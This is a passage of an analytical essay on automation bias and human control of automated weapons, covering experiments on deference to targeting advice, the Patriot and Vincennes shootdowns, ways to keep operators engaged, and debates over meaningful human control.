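A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Complacency could explain this, but people could also be reasonably relying more on automation that is usually right. To show bias, an experiment has to find that people defer to the automation more than its accuracy justifies. The students who authorised simulated strikes for two hours deferred too much at the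 start of their mission, before they had time to tire. But the students who judged factory items with a strong aid relied on it too little.

### Consent and exception with up to four aircraft

Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper compared the two rules in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002). Twelve people looked for targets with one, two and four simulated aircraft, working by hand, under management by consent and under management by exception. Some had software that was always right, while others had software that was right 95 per cent of the time, the same rate as in the calculation above. The researchers did not tell them which they had.

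Participants performed clearly better under management by consent than under either manual control or management by exception. Their ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust were less consistent, because the effect of each rule on these ratings depended on the number of aircraft and the software's reliability.

This is weak evidence that consent is the safer rule even when people pay attention. The experiment split only twelve people between two kinds of software, and at an error rate of 5 per cent a participant would see only one wrong recommendation in every twenty. The results are therefore more useful for comparing overall performance than for estimating how many wrong targets each rule lets through.

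### A ranked list of missiles

Cummings and Guerlain tested what happens when a computer ranks the options. Sixty-four students chose which in-flight Tomahawk missile to redirect to a new target. They had about an hour and a half of training, passed a quiz and then worked from a printed table of missiles and targets. In one of their two trials, shaded circles also showed the computer's rating of how well each candidate missile suited the target, while in the other they had only the table. For half of the students, the trial with circles included intelligence that the computer's formula could not take into account, which made its first choice wrong.

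The circles made people decide faster but did not significantly improve accuracy. Students gave more wrong answers when the computer's first choice was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024), yet they decided just as quickly. Their speed is at least as worrying as their errors, because anyone weighing a conflict between the intelligence and the circles would probably have slowed down.

The errors alone do not prove automation bias. Students with a wrong recommendation also had an extra fact to take into account, and might have done worse even without the circles. Cummings and Guerlain accept that their test does not establish cause and effect. They describe a study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft, which made a better comparison because it included pilots who received no advice. Compared with those pilots, the ones with accurate advice did better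 and the ones with wrong advice did worse, so the wrong advice itself seems to have caused the poorer performance. Cummings and Guerlain left the ranking out of their next prototype.

### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people worthless advice about whether targets were enemies or civilians. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each image marking enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and did not tell them whether their answers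 were right.

| Result | In the laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the first answer | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Went against the first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The online group ended up doing worse than a coin toss because the researchers had the robot contradict half of all answers, whether they were right or wrong. Since 65 per cent of the first answers were right, the robot was right only about 35 per cent of the time when it disagreed.

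Participants were selective about when they gave way to the robot. If their first answers were as accurate in the trials with disagreement as overall, the laboratory averages imply that they abandoned about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. Holbrook and colleagues report the same pattern online, but the online averages do not fit it. Participants who kept their answer had started out more confident (66 out of 100) than those who changed it (49). In the laboratory, those who changed were no more confident afterwards than before, so they had gone along with the robot without being convinced.

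The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, people changed their answer in 68 per cent of disagreements with a humanoid robot, 69 per cent with a talking machine and 65 per cent with a machine that only displayed its answer in a text box. Of the three, the text-only machine is the most similar to software that draws a box around a truck.

The participants were clearly biased in that they gave weight to random advice, but they had no way of finding out that it was random. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Someone who is unsure and believes that a partner sees better has good reason to defer, so the mistake was mostly in the belief. A military operator could have better grounds for such a belief if given the software's test results, and worse grounds if given only the manufacturer's brochure.

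Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not model real target identification. Participants could not look again because the symbol had gone, whereas an operator with time left can zoom in on the driver. Participants also answered before the robot did. Committing to an answer may help people stick to it. If so, an operator who sees the software's label first would be easier to sway. Caring about the outcome had some effect, since participants were less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, but most still deferred to the robot.

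### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues found much less deference, particularly among future officers. They compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 civilians from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. In some trials they received no advice. In the others, they could change their answer after receiving advice that the researchers attributed to an AI system or a human analyst.

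The paper contains several rates with different denominators, and they are easy to confuse.

| Measure | Civilians | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of the easier AI trials | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) | 20 of 516 (3.9%) |
| The same, as a modelled share of easier trials in which the AI was wrong (870 trials in all) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Changed the answer after any advice, human or AI | 23% of 6,254 | 14% of 2,072 |
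| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |

The first row understates the problem because its denominators include trials in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The second row is a better guide. For the third row, the paper's tables give 23 and 14 per cent, but its text gives 11.6 and 6.5 per cent and does not explain the difference. In all of these figures, the cadets' rate is roughly half the civilian rate or slightly more than half.

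Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and call this *algorithm aversion*, an unwarranted distrust of automation. That figure is doubtful. They write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but their count of 1,592 is close to the number of all the easier trials in which civilians had AI advice (702 people × 5 trials × 0.45 = 1,580). If they kept all of these trials, the 45 per cent includes many people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

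The same problem makes it unsafe to compare the civilians' 18 per cent with the 58 per cent from Holbrook and colleagues' laboratory, which counted only disagreements. The tasks also differed in a way that matters for a veto, because people in the easier aircraft trials could check the picture against a guide, while those in the robot experiment had only a fading memory.

Training is one possible reason for the cadets' better results. They sensibly changed their answers more often when the researchers described the source as thoroughly tested (8.5 per cent) than as still undergoing tests (4.6 per cent), and whether the source was human made no significant difference. But the cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians' practice score was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical model allowed for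 practice scores, though five practice trials are a rough measure of skill.

Another possible reason is timing, since the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that identifying aircraft had not changed and that the average person's knowledge of AI had probably changed little. The first point is true, but attitudes to AI could still have changed in those three years. More civilians agreed than disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed. The cadets may have learned that scepticism at West Point or from three years of using chatbots that make mistakes. A civilian sample from 2025 would help to separate these explanations.

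The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the survey and earned a tiny amount of course credit. The survey was too short for fatigue to explain the results, but also too short for the cadets to build up trust in the software. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so nobody spent months with software that hardly ever failed. The experiment therefore can't show whether the cadets would stay cautious after that kind of experience.

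### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot crews of 2003 had spent longer with their automation. Hawley (2017) traces the trouble back several decades in *Patriot Wars*. He was a US Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s. One of its engineers told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among aircraft that were harder to tell apart. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

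In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step of a launch. The Army was very pleased with the results. Hawley warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode but "got nowhere".

The Army also knew that Patriot was poor at identifying aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) describes an Army briefing that reported too few positive identifications in exercises and recommended manual operation. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel that reviewed the shootdowns, concluded that the batteries had too much autonomy, that identification systems performed poorly and that the military failed to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The panel called the fault "not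 exactly a surprise", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

The panel still called Patriot a "substantial success". Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that it had apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles, as well as the two friendly aircraft, whose three crew members died. Hawley likewise counts two friendly aircraft among 11 targets. The odds that a Patriot shot was right were therefore 9 to 2, far worse than the 19 to 1 in the earlier calculation. A crew that knew this should have been more willing to veto.

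The stakes, however, favored launching. A class presentation on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) estimated that failing to launch could kill thousands of people, and a wrong launch fewer than ten. Suppose a needless veto is 100 times as bad as a wrong launch, and the odds are 9 to 2 that launching is right. A veto is then justified only if the evidence against launching is stronger than 450 to 1. These rough figures suggest why a careful crew might hardly ever veto. They don't apply to the operator watching the truck, who usually has less to lose by waiting.

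The American F/A-18 was shot down even though nothing could fire until a person made a launcher ready. After the British Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had crews put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. In effect, this turned management by exception into management by consent.

Radar interference then made a false missile appear on the screen. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. The order worked as an approval, although the officer had not decided to approve anything.

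Crews could abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and a case of hindsight bias. Hawley writes that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

Others put more of the blame on the operators' state of mind. Cummings and colleagues attribute the Patriot incidents to automation bias. Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence artillery, saw a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. Vane asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, accepts that human error played a part but points to an earlier cause, a gap between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who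 wrote its software.

Hawley's and Ding's explanations fit the F/A-18 case better. An alert officer who was suitably skeptical of computers could have given the same order, because the mistake was about what the order would do. Automation bias may help explain why people believed the false missile was real. To show this, one would have to establish that they disregarded good reasons to doubt it, and the board and Hawley disagree about how clear the evidence was at the time.

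### The airliner that the computer got right

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system, AEGIS, had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Kahn and colleagues use the case to illustrate the harm that algorithm aversion can do, but Cummings and colleagues' account suggests that the crew misread their computers more than they distrusted them. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing, and they mistook its civilian identification signal for a military one. Cummings and colleagues blame a complicated display designed for battles in the open ocean, and Ding also considers software development central to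 the disaster.

The Vincennes crew also misidentified the airliner because they expected an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, the year before, and the Vincennes had fought Iranian gunboats that morning. The crew decided early that they were facing a fighter and discounted evidence that did not fit. Airliners flew the route on a published timetable, so before anyone looked at the radar, the aircraft was much more likely to be an airliner. Relying on those odds would have stopped the crew from firing, whereas in the truck example it leads an operator to approve some wrong strikes.

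Teaching the crew to distrust their screens would not have helped, because the correct altitude was on them.

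## Ways of keeping operators engaged, and how well they work

The right remedy depends on how the operator fails. A break may help a driver who has stopped watching the road, but it would not have shown the Vincennes crew that the airliner was climbing. Most remedies target attention, which is part of cognitive engagement, or give the operator more to do, which raises behavioural engagement. Some also target motivation, but hardly any address moral feeling.

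### Handing work back when engagement falls

*Adaptive automation* changes the computer's share of the work while the operator is on duty. In the closed loop that Pope and colleagues introduced at NASA, the computer gives the operator a task when the EEG engagement index falls and takes it back when the index recovers. Having something to do is meant to restore the operator's attention.

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, multiplied the usual ratio by 20, averaged it over the last 20 seconds and updated it every two seconds. With invented readings, and steering with a joystick as the task that changes hands, one cycle might go like this:

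1. In a practice session, the person's index averages 6.7, which becomes the baseline.
2. While the computer steers, the person's attention drifts. The last ten readings average 6.5, which is below the baseline, so the computer hands over the joystick.
3. Steering takes effort, and each new reading is 7.0. The average still includes older readings, so it does not pass 6.7 until the fifth new one, ten seconds later.
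4. The computer takes the steering back, the readings start to fall, and the cycle begins again.

In the experiment, the computer kept the steering for an average of ten seconds at a time. Handing steering back to the operator would be impractical for many aircraft, so a designer might hand back a search task instead. The lag is harder to avoid, and ten seconds would take up two-thirds of a 15-second countdown.

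In Freeman's 1995 experiment, people steered slightly better when the system gave them work as their attention fell than when it did the reverse. But the reverse rule is a weak comparison, because it takes work away just as attention falls. A *yoked* control group would be fairer. Each member gets the same sequence of handovers as a partner in the main group, regardless of their own brain signals.

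Experiments with yoked groups have given mixed results. *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) reports that, among 36 people, the loop improved steering and reduced workload compared with yoked and random handovers. Bailey and colleagues added a task closer to vetoing. When a gauge strayed, a red light normally came on and the automation corrected the fault, but sometimes the light stayed off and the students had ten seconds to notice and press a key. Those in the loop caught 87 per cent of these failures and yoked students 77 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 36 students in the analysis, the experiment could have been too small to detect a real benefit.

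The loop did seem to help students whose questionnaire answers suggested that they trusted automation too readily. They remembered the readings on other gauges about as well as everyone else when their own brain signals controlled the handovers, but worse when a partner's did. This was one positive result among many comparisons, and remembering a gauge reading is different from noticing a mistake by the automation.

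Freeman (2000), in *Biocybernetic Control of Vigilance Task Parameters*, tested the loop on a 40-minute watch with no steering. Students saw a pair of lines 20 times a minute and reported when the lines were taller than usual. The rate rose to 60 times a minute when a student's index fell, and dropped to six when it rose. Detection improved between the first ten minutes and the last. Under the reverse rule, detection fell below 50 per cent.

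However, the yoked partners of the students who improved also did better after an early dip. The changes of pace may therefore have helped whether or not they matched the individual's brain signals. Freeman drew a similar conclusion and wanted the experiment repeated. If that conclusion is right, changing the pace on a timer might work as well as using a headset. Alternatively, people may lose attention at similar times, so that a partner's schedule happened to suit them.

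The case for physiological loops is stronger when the operator has too much to do. In *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task* (2007), Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell used bodily signals to detect high workload in people operating simulated aircraft. Providing automated help at those moments significantly improved performance. A supervisor with proposals from five aircraft might benefit similarly, but an operator watching an empty road has no excess work to hand over. Either use would require a headset, calibration for each operator and some tolerance for false alarms.

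### Delegating by contract

*Adjustable autonomy* lets the operator decide how much the computer does. This removes the need for the headset, but deciding takes effort. In Bailey and colleagues' second experiment, another group of students could press the space bar to have the computer steer for ten seconds. They made larger errors on a fuel management task than yoked partners who received the same help without asking. They also rated their workload at 73.5 out of 100, compared with 60.5 for their partners. Students who asked for help more often steered less accurately, though they may have asked because they were steering poorly.

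Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT), which Taylor helped to develop for fast jets, lets the operator make many of these choices before the mission by agreeing a set of contracts that specify what the computer may do in each task. For the watch over the road, one contract might let the software fly the route and mark vehicles by itself, while another lets it carry out a strike only after approval. PACT has six levels, from full human command to full automation. At the "in support" level, the computer acts only with authorisation, as in management by consent. At the next level, "direct support", it acts unless the operator revokes the action, as in management by exception.

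PACT mainly targets cognitive engagement, because the operator has to think through the limits in advance, while rested and under no time pressure. Draper and colleagues argue for this approach on the grounds that commanders have successfully delegated to human subordinates throughout the history of warfare. But a human subordinate who sees that an order no longer fits the situation can ask whether the commander still means it, while software can do this only if its designers anticipated the change.

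A contract also does little to keep the operator watching in the third hour. The operator may forget its terms, as the officer directing the Patriot batteries may have forgotten that they were in automatic mode. A PACT display would always have to show the current limits and what each command would do under them.

### Changing the watch

Operators may stay more attentive if they can act on what they notice, as people did when Parsons and colleagues let them destroy the threats they had spotted. A control station could have operators mark suspicious vehicles or direct the camera themselves. This would increase behavioural engagement, and it would improve the veto if operators learned something about the vehicle from the extra looking. Requiring only a click every five minutes would show that someone was there but not that they had checked anything.

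Bodala and colleagues tried to maintain attention by making the task harder. Twelve students watched a simulated factory for an intruder in military uniform, who appeared every 60 to 90 seconds. After 15 dull minutes, simulated rain obscured the scene for three minutes in every five. The average response time fell from 4.6 to 3.65 seconds, and the researchers interpreted changes in brain and eye measures as signs of greater engagement.

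The rain always came after the dull period, so the students had also had more practice. Four other people did the task both with and without rain, which is too few to draw a conclusion. Rain also changes what the eyes have to do, so faster eye movements need not mean better attention to the intruder. And nobody would deliberately obscure the picture of a real target. A secondary task, such as checking reports from another unit, would be safer, but it could take the operator's eyes off the truck at the wrong moment. Background music leaves the eyes free, and Al-Shargie and colleagues cite an experiment in which it increased detection in a visual watching task, particularly under more complicated conditions.

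The evidence for shorter watches is stronger, because Mackworth's half-hour break restored performance. European rules for airport security normally limit X-ray screeners to 20 minutes of continuous viewing, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. Screeners can rotate easily because each bag is a separate case. Dividing an eight-hour watch over one road into 20-minute turns would mean 23 handovers, and each new operator would have to learn what had already happened there. The incoming operator could watch alongside the outgoing one for a few minutes, but that would require more people, and the main aim of automation has been to use fewer.

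Stimulants can help an operator who has had too little sleep, which is a different problem from a dull task. In their review, Al-Shargie and colleagues describe a test of modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, on 18 helicopter pilots. The pilots reported staying more alert than with a placebo, but feeling alert doesn't guarantee better judgment of targets. They also describe weak electrical stimulation of the brain, which improved detection in a simulated air traffic control task but slowed reactions in another experiment.

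### Planted targets

In Freeman's second experiment, telling people about their mistakes improved performance more than adjusting the task to their brain signals. Forty students again looked for taller lines. Some heard a tone when they missed one, while the others heard tones unrelated to their performance. Students with real feedback detected more of the medium and large signals and responded in 614 milliseconds on average, compared with 688 for the others. The direction of the loop that adjusted the task to brain signals made no significant overall difference to detection. But feedback did not clearly stop detection from declining over time. Across all the students, detections fell from 61 per cent in the first ten minutes to 43 per cent in the last.

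The tone worked because the computer had data on which lines were taller. A control station rarely has data on which proposals are wrong, but it could insert some deliberate errors. Airports do this with *threat image projection*, which adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A message then tells the screener either that the weapon they flagged was a test or that they missed it. The method gives screeners a reason to keep checking and gives managers a record of hits that real bags could not provide. If an operator vetoed 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the hit rate would run from about 71 to 87 per cent, which is far more useful than an estimate from five real errors.

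Planted targets also counter people's tendency to miss targets that rarely appear. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people missed about 30 per cent of targets in a laboratory version of baggage screening when 1 per cent of the images contained one, but 7 per cent when half did. Bailey and colleagues found a similar pattern in their second experiment, where students caught 91 per cent of the automation's failures when it failed often and 80 per cent when it failed less often.

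More frequent errors may simply make people more willing to report one, which has a price. In the earlier example, Operator B stops only a quarter of wrong strikes when the software is wrong once in 1,000 proposals. Suppose the military adds about 500 wrong proposals to every 10,000 real ones, so that 5 per cent of the total are wrong. If B adjusts to this rate and cannot tell the fakes from the real ones, the results for the real proposals would be:

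| | Without planted errors | With planted errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong strikes stopped, of 10 | 2 or 3 | 8 |
| Right strikes stopped, of 9,990 | About 5 | About 400 |

B stops five or six more wrong strikes, but also nearly 400 more right ones, or about 70 for each wrong strike prevented. A commander would accept that trade-off only if they considered a wrong strike more than about 70 times as bad as a needless veto. B's sensitivity is the same in both columns. Planted errors would be much more worthwhile if they prevented lapses, because B would then look at more proposals without becoming more inclined to veto them.

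Fakes are much more dangerous in a control station than at an airport. A screener who misses a projected gun lets through a bag with no gun in it, but when an operator approves a planted strike, only another piece of software prevents a real weapon from being fired at real people on the road. Under management by exception, the operator could set off the same sequence by looking away. An operator who suspects a test may also approve a genuine proposal too lightly, or lose time on a fake while a real one counts down on another screen.

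Draper and colleagues considered a related problem, training software that adds virtual objects to a display of real ones. They called unsafe reactions to virtual objects "simply unacceptable" and wanted operators always to know which objects were virtual. A Dutch training system for fighter aircraft does this by putting a small "v" beside each virtual symbol. Such labels are sensible for training, but they would reveal a secret test to the operator. Disabling the weapon during tests would also reveal the test if the operator could see that the weapon was disabled. If this were hidden, operators would not know whether their weapon was live, which is information they need.

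Secretly testing operators with fake proposals is therefore hard to justify on a live armed watch. It would be safer to take operators off the watch for short sessions in which they judge a mixture of right and wrong proposals on recorded video and learn the answers immediately. Operators would know they were being tested, so the results might exaggerate how well they check proposals at other times. But they would still get practice and feedback, and no software fault could turn a missed fake into a real strike.

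### Changing the decision

An interface can also make the operator think before accepting the software's answer. In a *judgement-first* design, the software shows the truck without a label. The operator records whether it looks like a proper target and how confident they are, and only then sees the recommendation. This is meant to increase cognitive engagement, and it makes the label less likely to influence what the operator sees. It also leaves a record of the operator's unaided judgement.

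Answering before seeing advice doesn't stop people from deferring to it, as experiments by Holbrook and colleagues and by Kahn and colleagues showed. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so neither shows how much answering first helps.

A stricter rule would cancel the strike whenever the operator's first answer and the software disagree, whatever the operator decides later. Suppose operators are right 72 per cent of the time, as Holbrook and colleagues' laboratory participants were before they heard from the robot, and their mistakes are unrelated to the software's. Of 1,000 proposals, the rule would stop 36 of the 50 wrong strikes, but also about 265 of the 950 right ones. It would protect against deference, but the number of right strikes it stopped would depend heavily on how accurate the operators were.

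In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared ways of presenting an AI system's advice to 199 people, who chose lower-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in pictures of meals. Some people had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it and some had to click to see it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, compared with designs that showed the advice and an explanation straight away. People tended to dislike the designs that helped most. The task was very different from choosing whom to kill, but the experiment measured how people accept wrong recommendations, which is the error an operator with a veto needs to avoid.

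A forced delay on a strike should apply only to approval. Under management by consent, the software could lock the "approve" key for 30 seconds while leaving the veto available. Under management by exception, the countdown would have to be longer. A target may escape or attack during the delay, and a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile would not have time to wait.

*Showing evidence against the recommendation* addresses confirmation bias. Beside the label, the software might report that the suspect's truck has a roof rack and this one does not. In 1984 the psychologist Charles Lord and colleagues found that people judged evidence less one-sidedly when told to consider how they would have reacted to the opposite result. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did not help. A specific objection on the screen may therefore do more than a general warning to be careful. But the software can list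 only the mismatches it detects, so this would not help the operator whose file contains the wrong number plate. Listing trivial mismatches on every proposal would also teach operators to ignore the list.

### Immersive and multisensory displays

Draper and colleagues claim that a sense of presence sustains engagement, which is one argument for immersive control stations. They also expect sound, vibration and other cues to improve awareness of the situation. In *Immersive telepresence on the operation of unmanned vehicles* (2021), Fabris, Sangalli and colleagues identify the lack of such cues as a problem for remote drivers of ground vehicles.

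These are good reasons to expect help with driving. A joystick that shakes in turbulence could warn an operator about the air around the aircraft, but it would not help the operator tell who is in a truck on the ground. An operator can also feel more present without judging targets better. In a 2004 experiment by Morphew, Shively and Casey, people searching for targets with a simulated drone camera did worse and felt more unwell with a head-mounted display than with an ordinary monitor and joystick.

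That result comes from early equipment, so better displays might still help, but it is a reason not to assume that more immersion improves performance. To support the NATO group's claim, an experiment would need to show that people in an immersive station catch more wrong proposals late in a long watch than people at a normal screen. Immersion might also affect the operator's moral feelings by making the people beside the truck seem closer, but it could also make friendly troops seem closer and push the operator towards approving a strike.

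### Selection and training

Selection means choosing people who already have the necessary attention and motivation. Bailey and colleagues used a 20-item questionnaire on attitudes to everyday automation. In their first experiment, the half of the students whose attitudes were more complacent recalled 54.5 per cent of gauge readings correctly, while the other half recalled 73.3 per cent. The questionnaire costs little, but applicants who want the job could easily guess which answers look good. It also predicted how well students remembered gauge readings, which is quite different from predicting who can be trusted with a veto.

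Operators could also be selected for their experience with video games. Al-Shargie and colleagues describe studies in which players of action games detected more targets than other people. However, people with good attention may be more likely to enjoy such games, and the best performer in Hart's four-hour mission did not play them. Strict selection is also difficult when a force needs to grow. Lin (2017) notes that the US Air Force needs more drone operators and may have to recruit from new groups.

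Training can improve behavioural engagement by making operators less likely to accept recommendations without checking them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people manage a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some of them experienced the aid's failures, while the others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen it fail later checked significantly more of the information needed to verify its advice, but still did not check everything.

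Feedback during training may also have lasting effects. Al-Shargie and colleagues cite studies in which people who had received feedback on a watching task still performed better in a later session without it. The main drawback is time away from operations, and training would need repeating if the benefit faded over months of using accurate software.

### Busier operators and better vetoes

The main objection to all these measures is that they keep operators busy without improving the veto. It is persuasive for several of them, though a supervisor who saw only a log of activity might count them as successes. The NASA loop improved steering more clearly than it improved failure detection. Rain on the factory scene changed the students' brain activity and eye movements, but the evidence that they became better at recognising an intruder is weak. Hart's busiest participants answered questions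 about the mission's state less accurately.

The objection does not hold for measures that involve checking the automation. Showing people the automation's failures in training made them verify more of its advice, and requiring them to decide or wait first made them accept wrong advice less often. Telling people about signals they had missed also increased detection. In each case the researchers measured checking or errors directly, so the benefit was more than extra activity.

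These results come from students and volunteers who saw mistakes far more often than an operator with good software would. To test whether the benefits last, an experimenter would have to give participants weeks of practice with software that is almost always right, then present a few wrong proposals late in a watch, and count needless vetoes as well.

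## Whether human control requires an engaged operator

Feedback, practice sessions and shorter watches cost money and staff. An armed force could save both by giving a person a veto, whether or not that person is paying attention, and calling the result human control. The argument against this runs as follows:

1. Lethal force must rest on human judgement.
2. Only someone engaged with a particular strike can judge it.
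3. Approving a strike without being engaged with it is not judging it.
4. So a veto alone does not put the strike under human control.

Taylor held a version of this view in 2006 and warned against approving targets on automatic recognition alone. An operator who knows only that the software has labelled a truck as a target has no independent basis for agreeing or disagreeing.

Campaigners later proposed rules based on this idea. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, asked for "active cognitive participation in the attack" and enough time to deliberate. Article 36, a British campaign group, asked for adequate information about the context and "a positive action by a human operator". Operator A, who approves all 1,000 proposals without looking, performs a positive action each time but never participates cognitively. Article 36's wording would rule out management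 by exception, however closely the operator was watching, because letting the countdown run out is not a positive action.

### How close the judgement must be to the strike

Hardly any government says that machines should be held responsible for killing. Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the treaty's group of governmental experts, places the duties of the laws of war on states and individuals, "not on machines". This principle supports human judgement somewhere in the process, but not necessarily about each strike. The US Navy's Phalanx gun has been able to find, track and shoot down incoming missiles by itself since the 1970s, and a German system that protects vehicles reacts in under 0.4 seconds. Nobody can judge each of those shots, and few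 people object, because the targets are incoming missiles rather than people who might be civilians.

The argument therefore works best for targets like the truck, where the lawfulness of a strike depends on who is inside and who is nearby. Someone has to judge those facts, but it need not be the operator. An intelligence analyst who has studied the driver for a month may be far more engaged with the case than the operator, who would then only have to check that this is the same truck and that nothing has changed. The argument also does not always require moral feeling, since the alert but indifferent operator could apply a clear rule soundly.

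An operator who approves proposals quickly because the software is reliable is exercising judgement, but about the software rather than the particular target. Doctors rely on laboratory tests without repeating them, and an operator who knows that 95 per cent of proposals are right likewise has a reason to approve the next one. But someone could make that judgement once, before the shift. On Douer and Meyer's measure, an operator who always agrees contributes nothing to the outcome, however good the reason for agreeing.

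The conclusion therefore holds for strikes that depend on facts nobody can settle in advance. Engagement is still not enough for control, since the operator with the wrong number plate on file was fully engaged but lacked control.

### Control before the mission

Commanders decide where a vehicle may go and what it may attack, lawyers help to write the rules of engagement, and engineers decide what the software classifies as a truck. Some states would say that human control lies in these decisions. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the UN talks asked delegates whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a system selects its target. The talks' rolling text tends towards this view, since its measures for ensuring control include limits on the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of strikes.

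Suppose a commander allows at most three strikes, only on tanks, in one uninhabited valley, within two hours. These limits are real control, and they may protect civilians better than a tired operator would, because they don't depend on anyone staying attentive.

Ordering a strike in advance works less well against a truck than against a tank. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, so they are unlikely to have become civilian by the time of the strike, but a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying only civilians in the afternoon. The ICRC wanted states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets such as tanks, and to ban those that target people, who may surrender or be wounded after the commander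 gives the order.

Early control also needs engaged people. A commander can sign a list of permitted targets as carelessly as an operator clicks "approve", and one signature may cover fifty strikes. But the commander has more time to think than an operator with a 15-second countdown.

### Certifying the weapon instead

Cummings has made the more radical objection that, because people supervise automation badly, civilians may be safer if states demand proof that a weapon performs well than if they demand a human supervisor.

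The earlier figures for Operator B show how strong this case can be. With software that is wrong in 5 per cent of its proposals, B lets 100 wrong strikes go ahead in every 10,000 proposals. With software that is wrong once in 1,000, an operator who never looked would let through only 10. B, who needs much stronger evidence for a veto when errors are this rare, would stop only 2 or 3 of those 10 and would make about 5 needless vetoes. On these numbers, anyone who had to choose between better software and a more engaged operator should choose the software.

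It is difficult to know that the software is that good. To be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent proposals without an error, in conditions like those of the war in which it will be used. Those conditions change, partly because the enemy changes them. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) describes the problem in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that finds possible targets in satellite images and video. Snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder it, and its accuracy can drop below 30 per cent in deserts where the weather alters the landscape. Certification based on tests in clear weather would not establish that the software is reliable in a sandstorm.

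Simulation can supply more test cases, but Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, cautions that it gives only an indication of how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave. The coalition doubts that testers could reliably assess more complex weapons by simulation. The same caution applies to supervised weapons, because their operators also need to know how far to trust the software.

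People's reactions to Cummings's proposal will depend on why they want human control. If the purpose is to prevent wrongful deaths, the best arrangement is whichever one causes the fewest, and that may involve no operator. If killing a person without anyone having considered the case is wrong in itself, no error rate will make it acceptable. A disengaged operator is unsatisfactory on either view, because such an operator prevents few wrongful deaths and does not consider individual cases. Investigators can still blame the operator, as happened to the Patriot officer, but blaming a person who had no real chance to judge does little for accountability.

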